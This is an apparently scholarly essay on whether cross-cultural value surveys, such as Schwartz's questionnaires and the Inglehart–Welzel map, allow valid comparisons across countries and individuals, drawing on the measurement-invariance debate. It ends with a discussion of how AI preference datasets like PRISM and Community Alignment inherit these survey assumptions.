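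Schwartz's questionnaires do better on the exact tests, but the comparison favors them somewhat. Schwartz and Cieciuch fitted a separate model for each higher-order value, while Sokolov fitted four components and an overall value in a single model. Much of the support for the circle also comes from maps, which don't require an invariance test. The emancipative values index also does better by a similarly lenient standard. Rudnev notes that Welzel found roughly similar loadings across the ten zones using a less demanding kind of factor analysis.

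Sheppard and colleagues reviewed 233 publications on traits, values and beliefs and found no questionnaire with full scalar invariance across cultures, which is needed to make average scores fully comparable. They credit the 21-item PVQ with partial scalar invariance. That rating fits the comparison of Denmark and Spain, but it overstates how well the PVQ supports a ranking of all 20 countries in the European Social Survey's first round.

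The methods agree more about which concerns belong together. Respect for authority, custom and religion forms a recognisable cluster in Schwartz's conservation region, at the traditional end of the Inglehart–Welzel map, in the British "traditionalism" factor and among the goals that Turkish students described. These four clusters are similar even though the methods started from quite different places, but their boundaries vary, and the one on the Inglehart–Welzel map describes countries rather than individuals.

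The link between this cluster and concern for other people is less consistent. Among Americans, care and fairness formed one group of moral concerns, and loyalty, authority and purity formed another with no links to the first. Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) found all five closely connected among Iranians. The correlation between conservation and self-transcendence on the Schwartz circle is also positive in some populations and negative in others. So in one country, people who care a great deal about tradition may be more likely than their neighbours to put others' welfare first, while in another they may be less likely.

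## Does failing an invariance test make a comparison worthless?

Value surveys that cover many countries usually fail the test for scalar invariance, and specialists in these tests usually conclude that nobody should compare the countries' averages. In 2021, Christian Welzel, who built the emancipative values index, and Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart challenged that conclusion. They argued that a failed test is inconclusive, because it doesn't show that people in different countries understood the questions differently, and inconsequential, because the scores can still predict what theory says they should. Two teams published replies, Welzel and two of his co-authors answered them, and the argument has since spread from sociology to psychology.

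### Lopsided answers on closed scales

A closed scale has a lowest and a highest answer. Take two yes-or-no questions, and suppose half the respondents say yes to each. The answers can correlate perfectly, because the same people may say yes to both. Now suppose 95% say yes to the second question. Even if everyone who says yes to the first question also says yes to the second, another 45% of respondents say yes only to the second. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it can't be higher than

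(0.50 − 0.50 × 0.95) / (√(0.50 × 0.50) × √(0.95 × 0.05)) = 0.025 / 0.109 ≈ 0.23

This ceiling can differ between countries even when the questions mean the same thing to people in both. Two questions can be closely related in a country where 50% of people agree with each, but only loosely related in a country where 50% agree with one and 95% with the other. Factor analysis estimates loadings from these relations, so the loadings will probably differ and the invariance test will fail.

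The loadings can differ even if an item works the same way everywhere. Suppose the chance of a yes follows the same S-shaped (logistic) curve in two countries. In the first, half the people say yes, and raising the latent value by a tenth of a unit adds 2.5 percentage points to that share. In the second, 95% say yes, and the same increase adds only about half a point because the curve is flatter there. A linear model fitted to each country's answers will therefore give a much larger loading in the first country.

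In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) present a mathematical proof that large gaps between group averages produce non-invariance on closed scales. In *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, Zhirkov and Welzel (2024) look for this pattern in survey questions about sexual emancipation. They found that the differences between countries' factor solutions reflected little more than differences in how widely the answers were spread.

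Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered answer categories already exist. These models fit a curve instead of a straight line, so an item that works identically in two countries need not fail the test. This is a good answer to the claim that closed scales make the test useless, but the many failures that researchers have reported using straight-line models are still open to doubt. Also, no model can do much with very few dissenters. If 95% of 200 respondents give the same answer, the other ten provide nearly all the information about how that item relates to the rest.

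Welzel's proof also doesn't show what caused any particular failure. A translation that makes an item milder can push a country's average towards the top of the scale. The biased translation would then have caused the lopsided answers, and a researcher who blamed the failure on the scale would miss it.

### Does the value produce the answers?

Invariance tests rest on the idea that a value causes people's answers to the survey items that measure it. If security matters more to someone, she should agree more with every security item, so the items should correlate. Psychologists call this reflective measurement. In formative measurement, the researcher defines the score as a combination of the answers, and the items don't have to correlate. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption. A survey can add up the units people drink as beer, wine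 and spirits even if beer drinkers rarely drink wine.

Welzel and his co-authors treat emancipative values as formative. In a statement that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel argues that people can reach the same total through quite different answers, and that these mixtures of answers are interchangeable if equal totals lead to the same outcomes. He calls this "compositional substitutability". *Comparability of Formative Measures* (Sokolov, 2021) lists the signs of validity used in this approach, including strong correlations with the expected variables and a total score that predicts better than its separate items. On this view, it doesn't count against the index if tolerance of divorce and support for free speech are unrelated in some country.

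Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical reason for treating values this way and ignores how hard formative measures are to validate. Rudnev asks what a total would mean. A middling score on the index could come from tolerance of homosexuality, from wanting independent children, or from a moderate amount of both, and it isn't clear how one could make up for the lack of the other. By contrast, units of beer and wine can be added because they contain the same alcohol. Rudnev also objects that the formative approach lets a researcher declare that a concept exists without risk that the data will contradict it. Welzel answers that by this logic medicine could not define health.

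Welzel is right that researchers may define their concepts, but defining a concept doesn't make the items in it comparable across countries. If a glass of wine is twice as large in one country as in another, counting glasses will give a misleading comparison of how much people drink, even though the count involves no latent variable. Formative measurement removes the requirement that items correlate, but each answer still has to mean the same thing everywhere.

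This defence also works better for some instruments than others. As Rudnev points out, the Schwartz questionnaires must cover all ten values, but the items for any one value are supposed to be interchangeable. If two security items are unrelated in some country, Schwartz's own theory gives a reason to worry.

### Can prediction replace the test?

Critics of invariance testing prefer to judge a measure by its nomological validity, meaning whether it relates to other things as theory predicts. Kusano, Napier and Jost argued for this approach in 2025 using a questionnaire on system justification, the tendency to see one's society as fair and legitimate. Its eight statements include the claim that everyone has a fair shot at wealth and happiness. Other researchers had tested the same answers from 30 countries, found no scalar invariance and concluded that nobody should compare the countries'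 averages.

Kusano and colleagues sorted the countries by how much people's answers varied. The six countries with the most varied answers, including Britain, the United States and Russia, came close enough to scalar invariance to pass. The model fit poorly in the six with the least varied answers, such as Lebanon, Serbia and Greece, where most people agreed that the system was unfair. Kusano and colleagues conclude that countries do worse on the test because their people agree. They used an estimation method designed for ordered answers, so the reply by Meuleman and colleagues doesn't refute this result. But the two sets of countries also differ in other ways. The questionnaire was written for Americans, and three of the six countries that passed are English-speaking.

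Kusano and colleagues then applied the alignment method and found that 52% of the loadings and intercepts differed between countries, about twice the usual limit. Alignment also reduced the standard deviation of the country scores from 0.70 to 0.14, and the adjusted scores correlated with the raw averages at only .44. Yet the raw averages correlated at .60 with a World Bank index of government quality, more strongly than the adjusted scores did. They took this as evidence that the raw averages reflect real differences between countries, which the adjustment had largely removed.

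Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, agree that invariance shouldn't decide which studies may go ahead, but doubt that correlations with outside indices can separate real differences from bias. They simulated data resembling the system justification study and shifted how readily people in different countries agreed with the items. The correlations usually became weaker and less stable, but bias in the same direction as the real differences inflated them, and bias in the opposite direction suppressed them.

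A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose countries' true averages correlate at .30 with the quality of government, and the bias varies half as much between countries as the true averages do. If the bias is unrelated to either, the observed correlation is .27. If the bias correlates at .80 with the quality of government, and is related to the true averages only through the quality of government, the observed correlation rises to .57. If the bias instead correlates at −.80, perhaps because people under bad governments are afraid to criticise them, the observed correlation is −.10. Bias could therefore raise a weak correlation nearly to the .60 that Kusano and colleagues found, or make a real one disappear.

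Kusano and colleagues checked whether respondents' age and sex explained their results. Sterner and Goretzko reply that adjusting the total score for such differences doesn't fix items that work differently across groups. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) had made a similar case against Welzel in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, citing research on intelligence and response styles as well as their own simulations. Meuleman and colleagues argue that the whole approach is circular, because a researcher who correlates country scores with something else has already assumed that the scores are comparable.

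Successful predictions are still useful evidence if they could easily have failed. Kusano and colleagues recommend stating in advance both what a measure should correlate with and what it should not. This matters especially for comparisons between countries, because national wealth correlates with good government, schooling, health and much else. A questionnaire that mainly measured a response style common in rich countries would correlate with all of these. Rudnev argues that anyone looking for a variable that correlates with national income will certainly find one.

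The two sides sometimes disagree about what counts as bias. In Libya, where same-sex relationships are illegal, nearly all survey respondents reject homosexuality. According to Kusano and colleagues, Fischer's team regards the law's effect on the answers as bias, because people may be unwilling to say what they think, while Welzel's team regards the law as part of the culture that the index is supposed to measure. The answers may reflect what Libyans can say in public much better than what they privately think. A researcher has to decide which of these she is studying before she can call the item biased.

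### Is there a true difference to find?

Robitzsch and Lüdtke go further than Welzel and argue that invariance isn't a precondition for valid comparisons, because a comparison across a whole set of items is still well defined when some items work differently. Likewise, a drug trial can report an average effect even if the drug helps some patients more than others.

In the earlier example, one of the three security items has a higher intercept in country B. People in A average 3.80 on each item, and people in B average 3.96, 3.56 and 3.56. B scores 0.11 lower than A across all three items, and 0.24 lower across the two that work alike. A researcher who prefers the second figure excludes the extra 0.4 on the first item, which is about living in safe surroundings, from what she wants to measure. This is right if a translator made the item milder. But the same averages could also arise because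 people in B care about safe surroundings in particular, more than their other answers would suggest. The 0.4 would then be part of the difference in how much they value security, and removing it would make the comparison worse.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke therefore see no statistical reason to prefer partial invariance, alignment or the Bayesian method to a simple model that treats all items as equal. Researchers can't tell from a handful of items which method's assumption about the measurement differences is correct. Simulations don't settle this, because the person who writes the simulation chooses which assumption holds in it. With many countries, partial invariance may also compare Poland with Germany on one set of items and Poland with Austria on another, which is close to the problem of comparing unlike things that it was meant to prevent.

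They still want researchers to give substantive reasons for dropping an item and to provide evidence that translations are equivalent. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* suggests organising such reasoning by drawing a diagram of the possible causes of non-invariance and building those causes into the analysis.

Their argument works best when a fixed list of items defines what is being measured. The Schwartz values are hard to define that way, because researchers have measured them with questionnaires of 20, 21, 40 and 57 items. If Spain ranks above Denmark on security with one questionnaire and below it with another, we can't learn much about security from either ranking.

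Funder and Gardiner (2024) are more concerned with how the tests affect research. Bratt quotes them as calling the "prohibitionist tone" of the debate "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging". They worry that researchers who collect data abroad will find it harder to publish than those who survey students on their own campus. This is a good reason for journals not to reject papers automatically after a failed test, but it doesn't make any ranking more accurate.

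### Comparing correlations

Correlations within countries remain mostly valid when a scale fails the scalar test, so the evidence for the order of the Schwartz circle still holds. Comparing how strongly a value relates to something else in different countries also requires equal loadings, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke add that even these don't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose that in only one country, older people agree more with the item about safe surroundings because they are frailer, regardless of how much they value security in general. Age will then seem more strongly related to security in that country, even though the test found equal loadings in both. To rule this out, researchers have to include age in the model and check whether it affects single items directly.

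Welzel's arithmetic creates a problem for both sides, because lopsided answers can weaken correlations as well as make invariance tests fail, in both cases for no substantive reason. Most answers to the Schwartz questionnaires are on the "like me" side. If nearly everyone in a population answers "very much like me" to the benevolence items, correlations for benevolence may be weak simply because the answers barely vary. The sign of a correlation is more reliable than its size, since this ceiling limits how strong positive and negative correlations can be but doesn't turn one into the other.

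Correlations between country averages and outside indices, however, need comparable intercepts because they use averages. Sterner and Goretzko's warning therefore applies to them in full.

### Ranking countries

*Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* rejected the premise that patterns among individuals take priority over patterns among countries. Welzel later argued further for comparing countries on the grounds that averaging removes random error. If each person's answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the average of 1,500 people has an error of only about 0.03. But averaging doesn't remove an error that a whole country shares, such as an intercept that is too high.

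Bratt tested how much this matters in practice, using questions about trust from all the European Social Survey rounds between 2002 and 2024, which cover 39 countries and 546,954 people. He compared each country's simple average with a score from the alignment method. The adjustment hardly mattered for ranking countries on trust, since the two scores correlated at .994 or more for trust in other people and at .983 or more for trust in political institutions.

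The two measures of political trust correlated less strongly across rounds within a country, at .786 in Belgium and .904 in the United Kingdom. A likely reason is that trust varies less over time within a country than it does between countries, so the same measurement problem is proportionally larger. Simple averages also gave confidence intervals that were too narrow. Bratt recommends simple averages for describing countries, but only after checking them against another method.

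Agreement between the alignment method and simple averages doesn't show that both are right. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round replaced interviewers with self-completed forms. Reported trust in those countries was much lower than in the rounds before and after, while countries that kept interviewers had no such drop. Yet the alignment method found fewer measurement differences in the tenth round than in the ninth or eleventh, and its scores still correlated with the simple averages at .994 or above. The switch to self-completed forms had apparently lowered answers to all the trust items together, and invariance tests miss that kind of bias.

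The choice of items can affect a ranking more than the statistical adjustment does. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed a survey of trust in scientists with 69,534 respondents in 68 countries and regions. The survey's 12 items cover four aspects of trustworthiness. The data passed the metric test but not the scalar one, and alignment gave acceptable results for only two aspects, benevolence and openness. When Yang and Ma replaced the original scores with aligned scores for these two, the old and new rankings correlated at .971, but 62 countries changed places, by a median of three positions and at most 15.

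Most of this change came from dropping half the items. When Yang and Ma used the same six items for both scores, alignment changed the rank of 36 countries, by a median of one position, and the two rankings correlated at .995. The original study's association between distrust of scientists and populist attitudes also disappeared with the aligned scores. Dropping items was probably responsible for this too, since the regression results for the six-item scores didn't differ significantly with and without alignment.

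The trust surveys suggest that the broad order of countries is often still right when a scalar test fails, so countries near the top or bottom of the list usually belong in that part of it. The surveys don't support claims about which of two countries next to each other in the ranking should be higher. Even the broad order can be unreliable, as in the system justification study, where the raw and adjusted scores barely agreed. When the scores disagree this much, a researcher needs evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as interviews about what people had in mind when they answered.

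### Scoring individuals

Invariance testing is most justified when a score affects what happens to a person. Kusano and colleagues trace the method's rise to disputes about intelligence tests, in which applicants from one group could lose a place because the questions favoured another. They accept strict standards when scores are used to make decisions about individuals. The arguments about country averages don't help here, because averaging reduces random error for a country but not in one person's score, and she gains nothing from a questionnaire that works well for her country on average.

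Even a questionnaire that passes the scalar test can mislead about individuals. Scalar invariance means that two people who hold a value equally strongly will get the same score on average. Someone interpreting a score needs to know the reverse: whether two people with the same score hold the value equally strongly. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that they may not if they come from different groups. The expected difference between them, the second person minus the first, is

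difference = gap × (1 − ω₂) + (ω₂ − ω₁) × C

Here, the gap is how much higher the second group's latent average is than the first's, ω₁ and ω₂ are the score's reliabilities in the two groups, and C is how far the shared score lies above the first group's average, converted to the latent scale. The first part arises because an unreliable score gives little information about a person, so the best guess stays close to her group's average. This part disappears only if the groups have the same average or the score is perfectly reliable.

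Sočan applied this to a ten-item questionnaire on resilience. People with more education averaged 0.342 standard deviations higher on the latent trait, and the questionnaire's reliability was .788 for them and .840 for people with less education. If two people get the average score of the less educated group, the one with more education is probably about 0.07 standard deviations more resilient. If they get the same score above 32.8 out of 40, the one with less education is probably more resilient. The errors from treating equal scores as equal resilience are small here because the questionnaire is fairly reliable and the groups are similar.

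Short value questionnaires are less reliable. The 21-item PVQ, for example, has an average alpha of .57. At that reliability, two people with identical scores from countries whose latent averages differ by one standard deviation would be expected to differ by 0.43 standard deviations on the latent value. A researcher could correct for this by moving each person's score towards their country's average, but then two people who gave the same answers would receive different scores because of where they live.

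## Does a shared structure mean that people share values?

Two people can fit the Schwartz circle equally well and want opposite things. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, work out from a person's most important value how she would rank all ten if she followed the circle exactly. The first two columns of numbers show these rankings for a person who puts security first and for one who puts stimulation first. Values equally far from the top one share a rank, so some ranks repeat or end in .5. The last column averages the two people's ranks.

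| Value | Security first | Stimulation first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Benevolence | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Conformity | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Tradition | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Security | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Power | 3 | 6.5 | 4.75 |
| Achievement | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Hedonism | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Stimulation | 9.5 | 1 | 5.25 |
| Self-direction | 9.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

Each person's priorities weaken steadily in both directions around the circle from their top value, as the theory predicts, yet the two rankings correlate at −.93. The two people face the same trade-offs but settle them in opposite ways. Evidence that the circle holds everywhere therefore doesn't show whether people agree about what matters most.

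### A common ranking

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked for such agreement using Schwartz's first questionnaire, which used abstract words. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, though some covered only one city. On average, benevolence ranked first, followed by self-direction and universalism (tied), security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. Schoolteachers in 56 countries and students in 54 ranked the values in nearly the same order.

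Individual countries mostly resembled the average. When Schwartz and Bardi correlated each country's scores on the ten values with the average of the other countries, the mean correlation was .92 for the 13 general samples, .90 for teachers and .91 for students.

Correlations this high still leave room for disagreement. A country could agree with the common ranking on the top three and bottom three values but reverse the four in the middle, putting hedonism fourth and security seventh. Its ranking would still correlate with the common one at .88, the median rank correlation that Schwartz and Bardi found among teachers. So people in two countries can agree that helping friends matters more than wealth but disagree about whether safety matters more than pleasure.

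African samples differed most from the common ranking, with average correlations of .80 for teachers and .73 for students. In every Black African sample, conformity came first and self-direction was unusually low, and students in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern. Schwartz and Bardi think unreliable answers explain part of this, because several of these samples didn't distinguish all ten values. But the African samples correlated with one another at more than .90, and random error would have made them differ from each other too. They seem to share a different set of priorities, or a different way of responding to a list of abstract words.

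The newer 57-item questionnaire gives a similar ranking. The table shows how average scores for eight of the 19 values were spread across the 49 cultural groups in Schwartz and Cieciuch's study. Scores are centred, so zero is the average answer across all items. A quarter of the groups scored below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper one.

| Value | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
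|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (caring for people close to one) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Self-direction (freedom of action) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Universalism (concern for all people) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Security (of society) | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Hedonism | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Universalism (nature) | −0.24 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Tradition | −0.94 | −0.72 | −0.33 |
| Power (over people) | −1.56 | −1.40 | −1.11 |

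In the finer division into 19 values, not all of universalism ranks near the top. Concern for all people ranks fifth by its median, but protecting nature ranks twelfth. Groups differ most on tradition, where the gap between the quartiles is 0.61, and least on personal security, where it is 0.15.

These averages come from data that failed the test for scalar invariance, and mostly from convenience samples. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore warn against using them as norms or comparing groups' averages. A small bias, such as one from a slightly milder translation, could reverse the order of societal security and hedonism, whose medians are only 0.09 points apart on a six-point scale, but not the order of benevolence and power over people, whose medians are more than two points apart.

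Invariance tests compare the same item across countries, so they don't address whether different items can be compared with each other. A researcher has to make that comparison to rank power below benevolence. If the items for power sound unpleasant in every language, power will come last everywhere, even among people who like having it. Schwartz and Bardi checked whether the choice of items mattered by randomly splitting the items for each value into two sets. The two sets gave scores for the ten values that correlated at .82 on average, after a correction for length. So the ranking doesn't depend on a few odd items, but the items in both sets could still make kindness sound better than ambition.

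*Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that, in a picture-based survey, 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 already had the priorities typical of adults. This makes it less likely that the wording of adult questionnaires produces the ranking. But the children lived in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand, so the study did not test the ranking in the countries where one would expect it to fail.

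### How much does a person's country reveal?

Even if two countries have the same average priorities, the people in them may disagree widely. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared variation between countries with variation within them. They used three questionnaires: one with students and teachers in 67 countries, one with representative samples in 19 European countries, and one with representative samples in 62 countries from the World Values Survey. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values.

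According to *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018), Fischer and Schwartz's results mean that country explains on average only 2 to 12% of the variation between individuals. The figure would be 0% if every country had the same average, and 100% if everyone within a country gave the same answer but countries differed. Knowing someone's nationality reduces the typical error in guessing their score on a value by 1% if country explains 2% of the variation, and by about 6% if it explains 12%.

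Random errors in people's answers look like differences between individuals, so they make this estimate understate how much country matters. If a questionnaire's reliability is .57, the average for the old 21-item version, an observed share of 12% corresponds to about 19% of the true variation. Errors that everyone in a country shares, such as those from a translation that is milder than the original, usually make countries look more different than they are. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out response styles as an explanation for their results, but that doesn't rule out problems with particular items.

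Fischer and Schwartz concluded that conformity was the only value whose pattern made it a good candidate for measuring culture as something people in a country share. This fits the African samples, where conformity also stood out most.

Another way to describe the same variation is to ask how much two countries' answers overlap. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, did this for 60 countries in the World Values Survey, using ten values and 12 other variables. If two countries' answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the averages are d standard deviations apart, the overlap is

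overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of d = 0.8 large, but it still leaves an overlap of 69%. If we pick one person at random from each of two countries that differ by this much, the person from the lower-scoring country will have the higher score about 29% of the time. According to *We're all more similar than we think*, a summary by the website ecnmy, countries overlapped by about 80% on average, less than groups defined by sex or religion did.

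These overlaps compare one variable at a time, so they understate how much countries differ overall. Suppose two countries differ by 0.25 standard deviations on each of ten uncorrelated values. They overlap by 90% on any one value but by only 69% on all ten together, because the small differences add up. Real values are correlated, so the exact figure would be different. Still, a person's whole profile can be a better guide to where she comes from than any single score.

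Nationality is therefore a poor proxy for an individual's values, although a large national sample can still describe a population. A panel with one member from each of 60 countries would probably include a wide range of priorities, but no member could represent her country. Nationality is a better guide to some narrower attitudes. In Libya, for example, nearly all respondents reject homosexuality. AI developers who use country as a stand-in for values need to know whether they are trying to capture values or these narrower attitudes.

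### Patterns among countries and among people

The average of the two people in the first table resembles neither of them. Every value has an average rank between 4.75 and 6, so the values are nearly tied, and power comes first, though neither person ranks it first. A country with equal numbers of these two types would have the same misleading average.

For this reason, Witte and colleagues argue that researchers should count how many people in a country have each type of ranking. They correlate each respondent's ranking with ten ideal ones, such as the two in the first table, and assign the respondent to a type only if the correlation is at least .50. People who fit no type form an eleventh group. This method would reveal the split in the imaginary country, but it discards information, because someone who narrowly prefers security and someone who cares about little else can end up in the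 same group.

Country averages can also be related in ways that individuals' values are not. Trust and tolerance could go together on the Inglehart–Welzel map without being related among individuals. Two values can even rise together across countries while one falls as the other rises within each country. Suppose three people in country A rate the importance of having authority and of being humble at 2 and 4, 3 and 3, and 4 and 2. Three people in country B give ratings of 3 and 5, 4 and 4, and 5 and 3. Within each country, the people who care more about authority care less about humility. But the averages are 3 and 3 in A and 4 and 4 in B, so the country that cares more about authority also cares more about humility.

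This pattern could arise if B is a hierarchical society that teaches some people to command and others to defer, which would raise the average importance of both authority and humility. A researcher who saw only the country averages might conclude that people who seek authority also tend to value humility, but she would be wrong about the individuals in both countries.

Schwartz has a separate theory for countries, with seven cultural values instead of ten individual ones. These values describe how societies deal with three problems. Societies can treat people as independent or as embedded in a group, with intellectual and emotional independence counted as separate values. They can get people to act responsibly through equality or through hierarchy. And they can encourage people to fit into the natural and social world or to master it. Schwartz and Bardi advise researchers to use dimensions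 derived from countries to understand cultural differences, and the ten individual values to describe the average person in a sample. Evidence that values form a circle among individuals therefore doesn't show that they form the same circle among countries, and failing to find it among countries would not count against the theory of individual values.

### The same value in different actions

People from different countries often seem to have different values, even when their priorities are similar. In a Canadian survey that Hanel, Maio and colleagues cite, three-quarters of Ontarians felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from their own. One possible reason is that people agree about a value in the abstract but picture different actions when they think of it.

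To test this, the researchers asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, mostly students, to describe situations in which a given value was important. The study covered 23 values, and about 25 to 45 people in each country described situations for each. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. For creativity, 57% of the British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of the Indians. Some answers reflected local conditions. Brazilians associated family security with electric fences, and Indians brought up caste when they wrote about equality.

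Large differences like these were rare, mainly because people within a country also disagreed. Only seven examples in Brazil and seven in the United Kingdom were given by at least half of the participants who answered for the value it illustrated. No example in India was that common, but the Indian participants answered in English, and the researchers found many of their answers hard to interpret.

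In a second study, Brazilian and British students saw 138 actions and chose which of six values each one promoted. Brazilians matched 94 of them to the intended value, and British students matched 110 of 137. For instance, British students rarely thought of saving water when asked about protecting the environment, but recognised the connection when they saw it. The multiple-choice format made matching easier, since the other five values were random alternatives.

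The students clearly disagreed about only five actions. One was living your own life and not following the crowd, which 83% of the British students matched to freedom and 84% of the Brazilians matched to self-discipline. Schwartz's theory places these values on opposite sides of the circle, with freedom under self-direction and self-discipline under conformity. A British and a Brazilian student could therefore admire the same person but disagree about which value she was living by.

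People can also agree on an abstract value but disagree about whom it covers, and a survey that measures only the abstract value would miss the disagreement. Hanel, Maio and colleagues describe earlier research in which Turks valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. In most European countries, people who cared more about equality also supported gender equality more, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative.

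Such differences make behaviour harder to predict from values, but not impossible. Schwartz and Bardi list studies from 19 countries in which values related as expected to voting, environmental behaviour, cooperation, religious observance and career choice. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 532 people from ethnic minorities about their values and everyday behaviour. Of the 19 values, 13 correlated most strongly with the behaviour the theory assigns to them. We would expect about one such match if the pairings were random.

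This is good evidence that the values mean roughly what the theory says they mean in a population far from where Schwartz developed it. It is weaker evidence about what people do, because the respondents rated their own behaviour, and someone who sees herself as generous may overstate both her values and her good deeds. The strongest correlation may also still be weak. Hanel, Maio and colleagues suggest that a value may predict an action better when people readily associate the two, but they had not yet tested this. If they are right, caring about the environment could predict recycling well in one country and poorly in another, even if people in both care about it equally.

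### From what people value to what is right

People can have different priorities without disagreeing morally. Someone who lives for adventure and someone who lives for safety may each think the other's life is fine. They disagree morally only if they make conflicting claims about what someone ought to do, such as whether a parent of small children may take up free climbing. *What Kinds of Value Motives* points out that people see their opinions on moral issues as objectively grounded and non-negotiable. Value surveys measure what guides the respondent's own life, so they don't show which of her values she would demand that others follow.

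People who rank values the same way in a survey can likewise come into moral conflict. Benevolence, the value people usually rank first, concerns those they are close to, so two parents who both rank it first may fight over the last place at a good school, each for her own child. An official who gives her cousin a job may rank benevolence and universalism exactly as her critics do and disagree with them only about which should take priority in a public office. People who agree on every value may also disagree about an action because they hold different factual beliefs, for example about whether nuclear power protects the environment.

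Some philosophers treat widespread disagreement as evidence that there are no objective moral truths. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that differences between moral codes are easier to explain by people's different ways of life than by some people misperceiving moral facts. Value surveys suggest that people share more priorities than one might guess from their customs, which weakens the premise that moral outlooks differ radically. But this evidence is indirect, because Mackie's argument concerns moral judgments, and people with similar priorities can make very different ones. Disagreement alone also doesn't show that nobody is right, since people have disagreed about the age of the Earth too.

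The opposite argument, that values must be right because nearly everyone holds them, depends on why people hold them. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies teach the values they need in order to function. In their account, benevolence ranks highest because families and small groups would fall apart without cooperation. Self-direction encourages people to solve problems and think of new ideas, and some room for pleasure keeps them from giving up on the group. They offer this account as plausible, without definitive evidence. If it is correct, people would agree on these values whether or not the values were morally right, so their agreement adds little evidence that the values are right.

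If morality exists to help people live together, then a value's usefulness to society is a reason to endorse it. But that view of morality's purpose needs its own defence, and it has consequences that many people would reject. In Schwartz and Bardi's account, concern for outsiders can threaten a group's solidarity during a conflict with another group. This may explain why people care less about outsiders in wartime, but it hardly shows that they should care less.

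David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that a conclusion about what ought to be doesn't follow from premises that only describe what is. Surveys can still matter to ethics when combined with a moral premise, and different premises lead to different conclusions from the same data. If a government should promote whatever most of its citizens care about, a survey showing that 80% put security above self-direction is a reason to favour security. If the government should protect people's freedom to live differently from their neighbours, the same survey shows that the other 20% may need that protection.

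## What do AI datasets and tests built on value surveys take for granted?

Preference data record which of several responses to a prompt a person, called an annotator, likes best. Developers use these data to train a language model to give responses like the preferred ones, either directly or by first training a reward model that predicts people's preferences.

If most annotators come from one population, the model mainly learns that population's preferences. Pluralistic alignment tries to make AI systems serve people with differing values, not one average person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others a secular one. A developer can learn this only if the annotators include both groups and are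 shown both replies.

A choice between replies also has to mean the same thing everywhere. If the religious reply reads naturally in Portuguese but stiffly in Hindi, Indian annotators may reject it for its style and so look less religious in the data than they are. This is the same item bias that affects surveys, except that the item here is a chatbot's reply.

Three public datasets illustrate the problem. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) derives preferences from existing value surveys instead of asking annotators.

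| Dataset | Who took part | What they judged | What has to carry across populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Model responses to their own prompts | Preferences shown on different prompts |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | Sets of four responses, some of them shared | The meaning and appeal of each response in five languages |
| PLURAL | 2,000 survey respondents from 20 countries | Survey questions, not model responses | The meaning of each survey answer, and its link to what people want from a chatbot |

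### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM's annotators wrote their own prompts and compared responses from 21 models. The dataset covers many countries, but more than 40% of the annotators came from the United States and Britain, and only nine came from India and one from Brazil. Only one annotator judged each prompt, so researchers can't compare how people in two countries react to the same responses, which an invariance test requires.

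Before collecting their own dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, a representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and showed each person 20 of them. Each prompt came with four responses. One was the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3, and the other three represented the two ends and the middle of a value dimension. For 70% of the prompts, this was one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational or survival versus self-expression.

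When people choose among responses instead of rating them, a habit of agreeing with everything can't affect the result. But their choices still depend on how attractive each response is in translation. The researchers scored a secular-rational choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, and averaged each person's scores. If a clumsy translation moves 10% of a country's choices from the secular-rational response to the balanced one, the country's average falls by 0.05 although nobody's values have changed.

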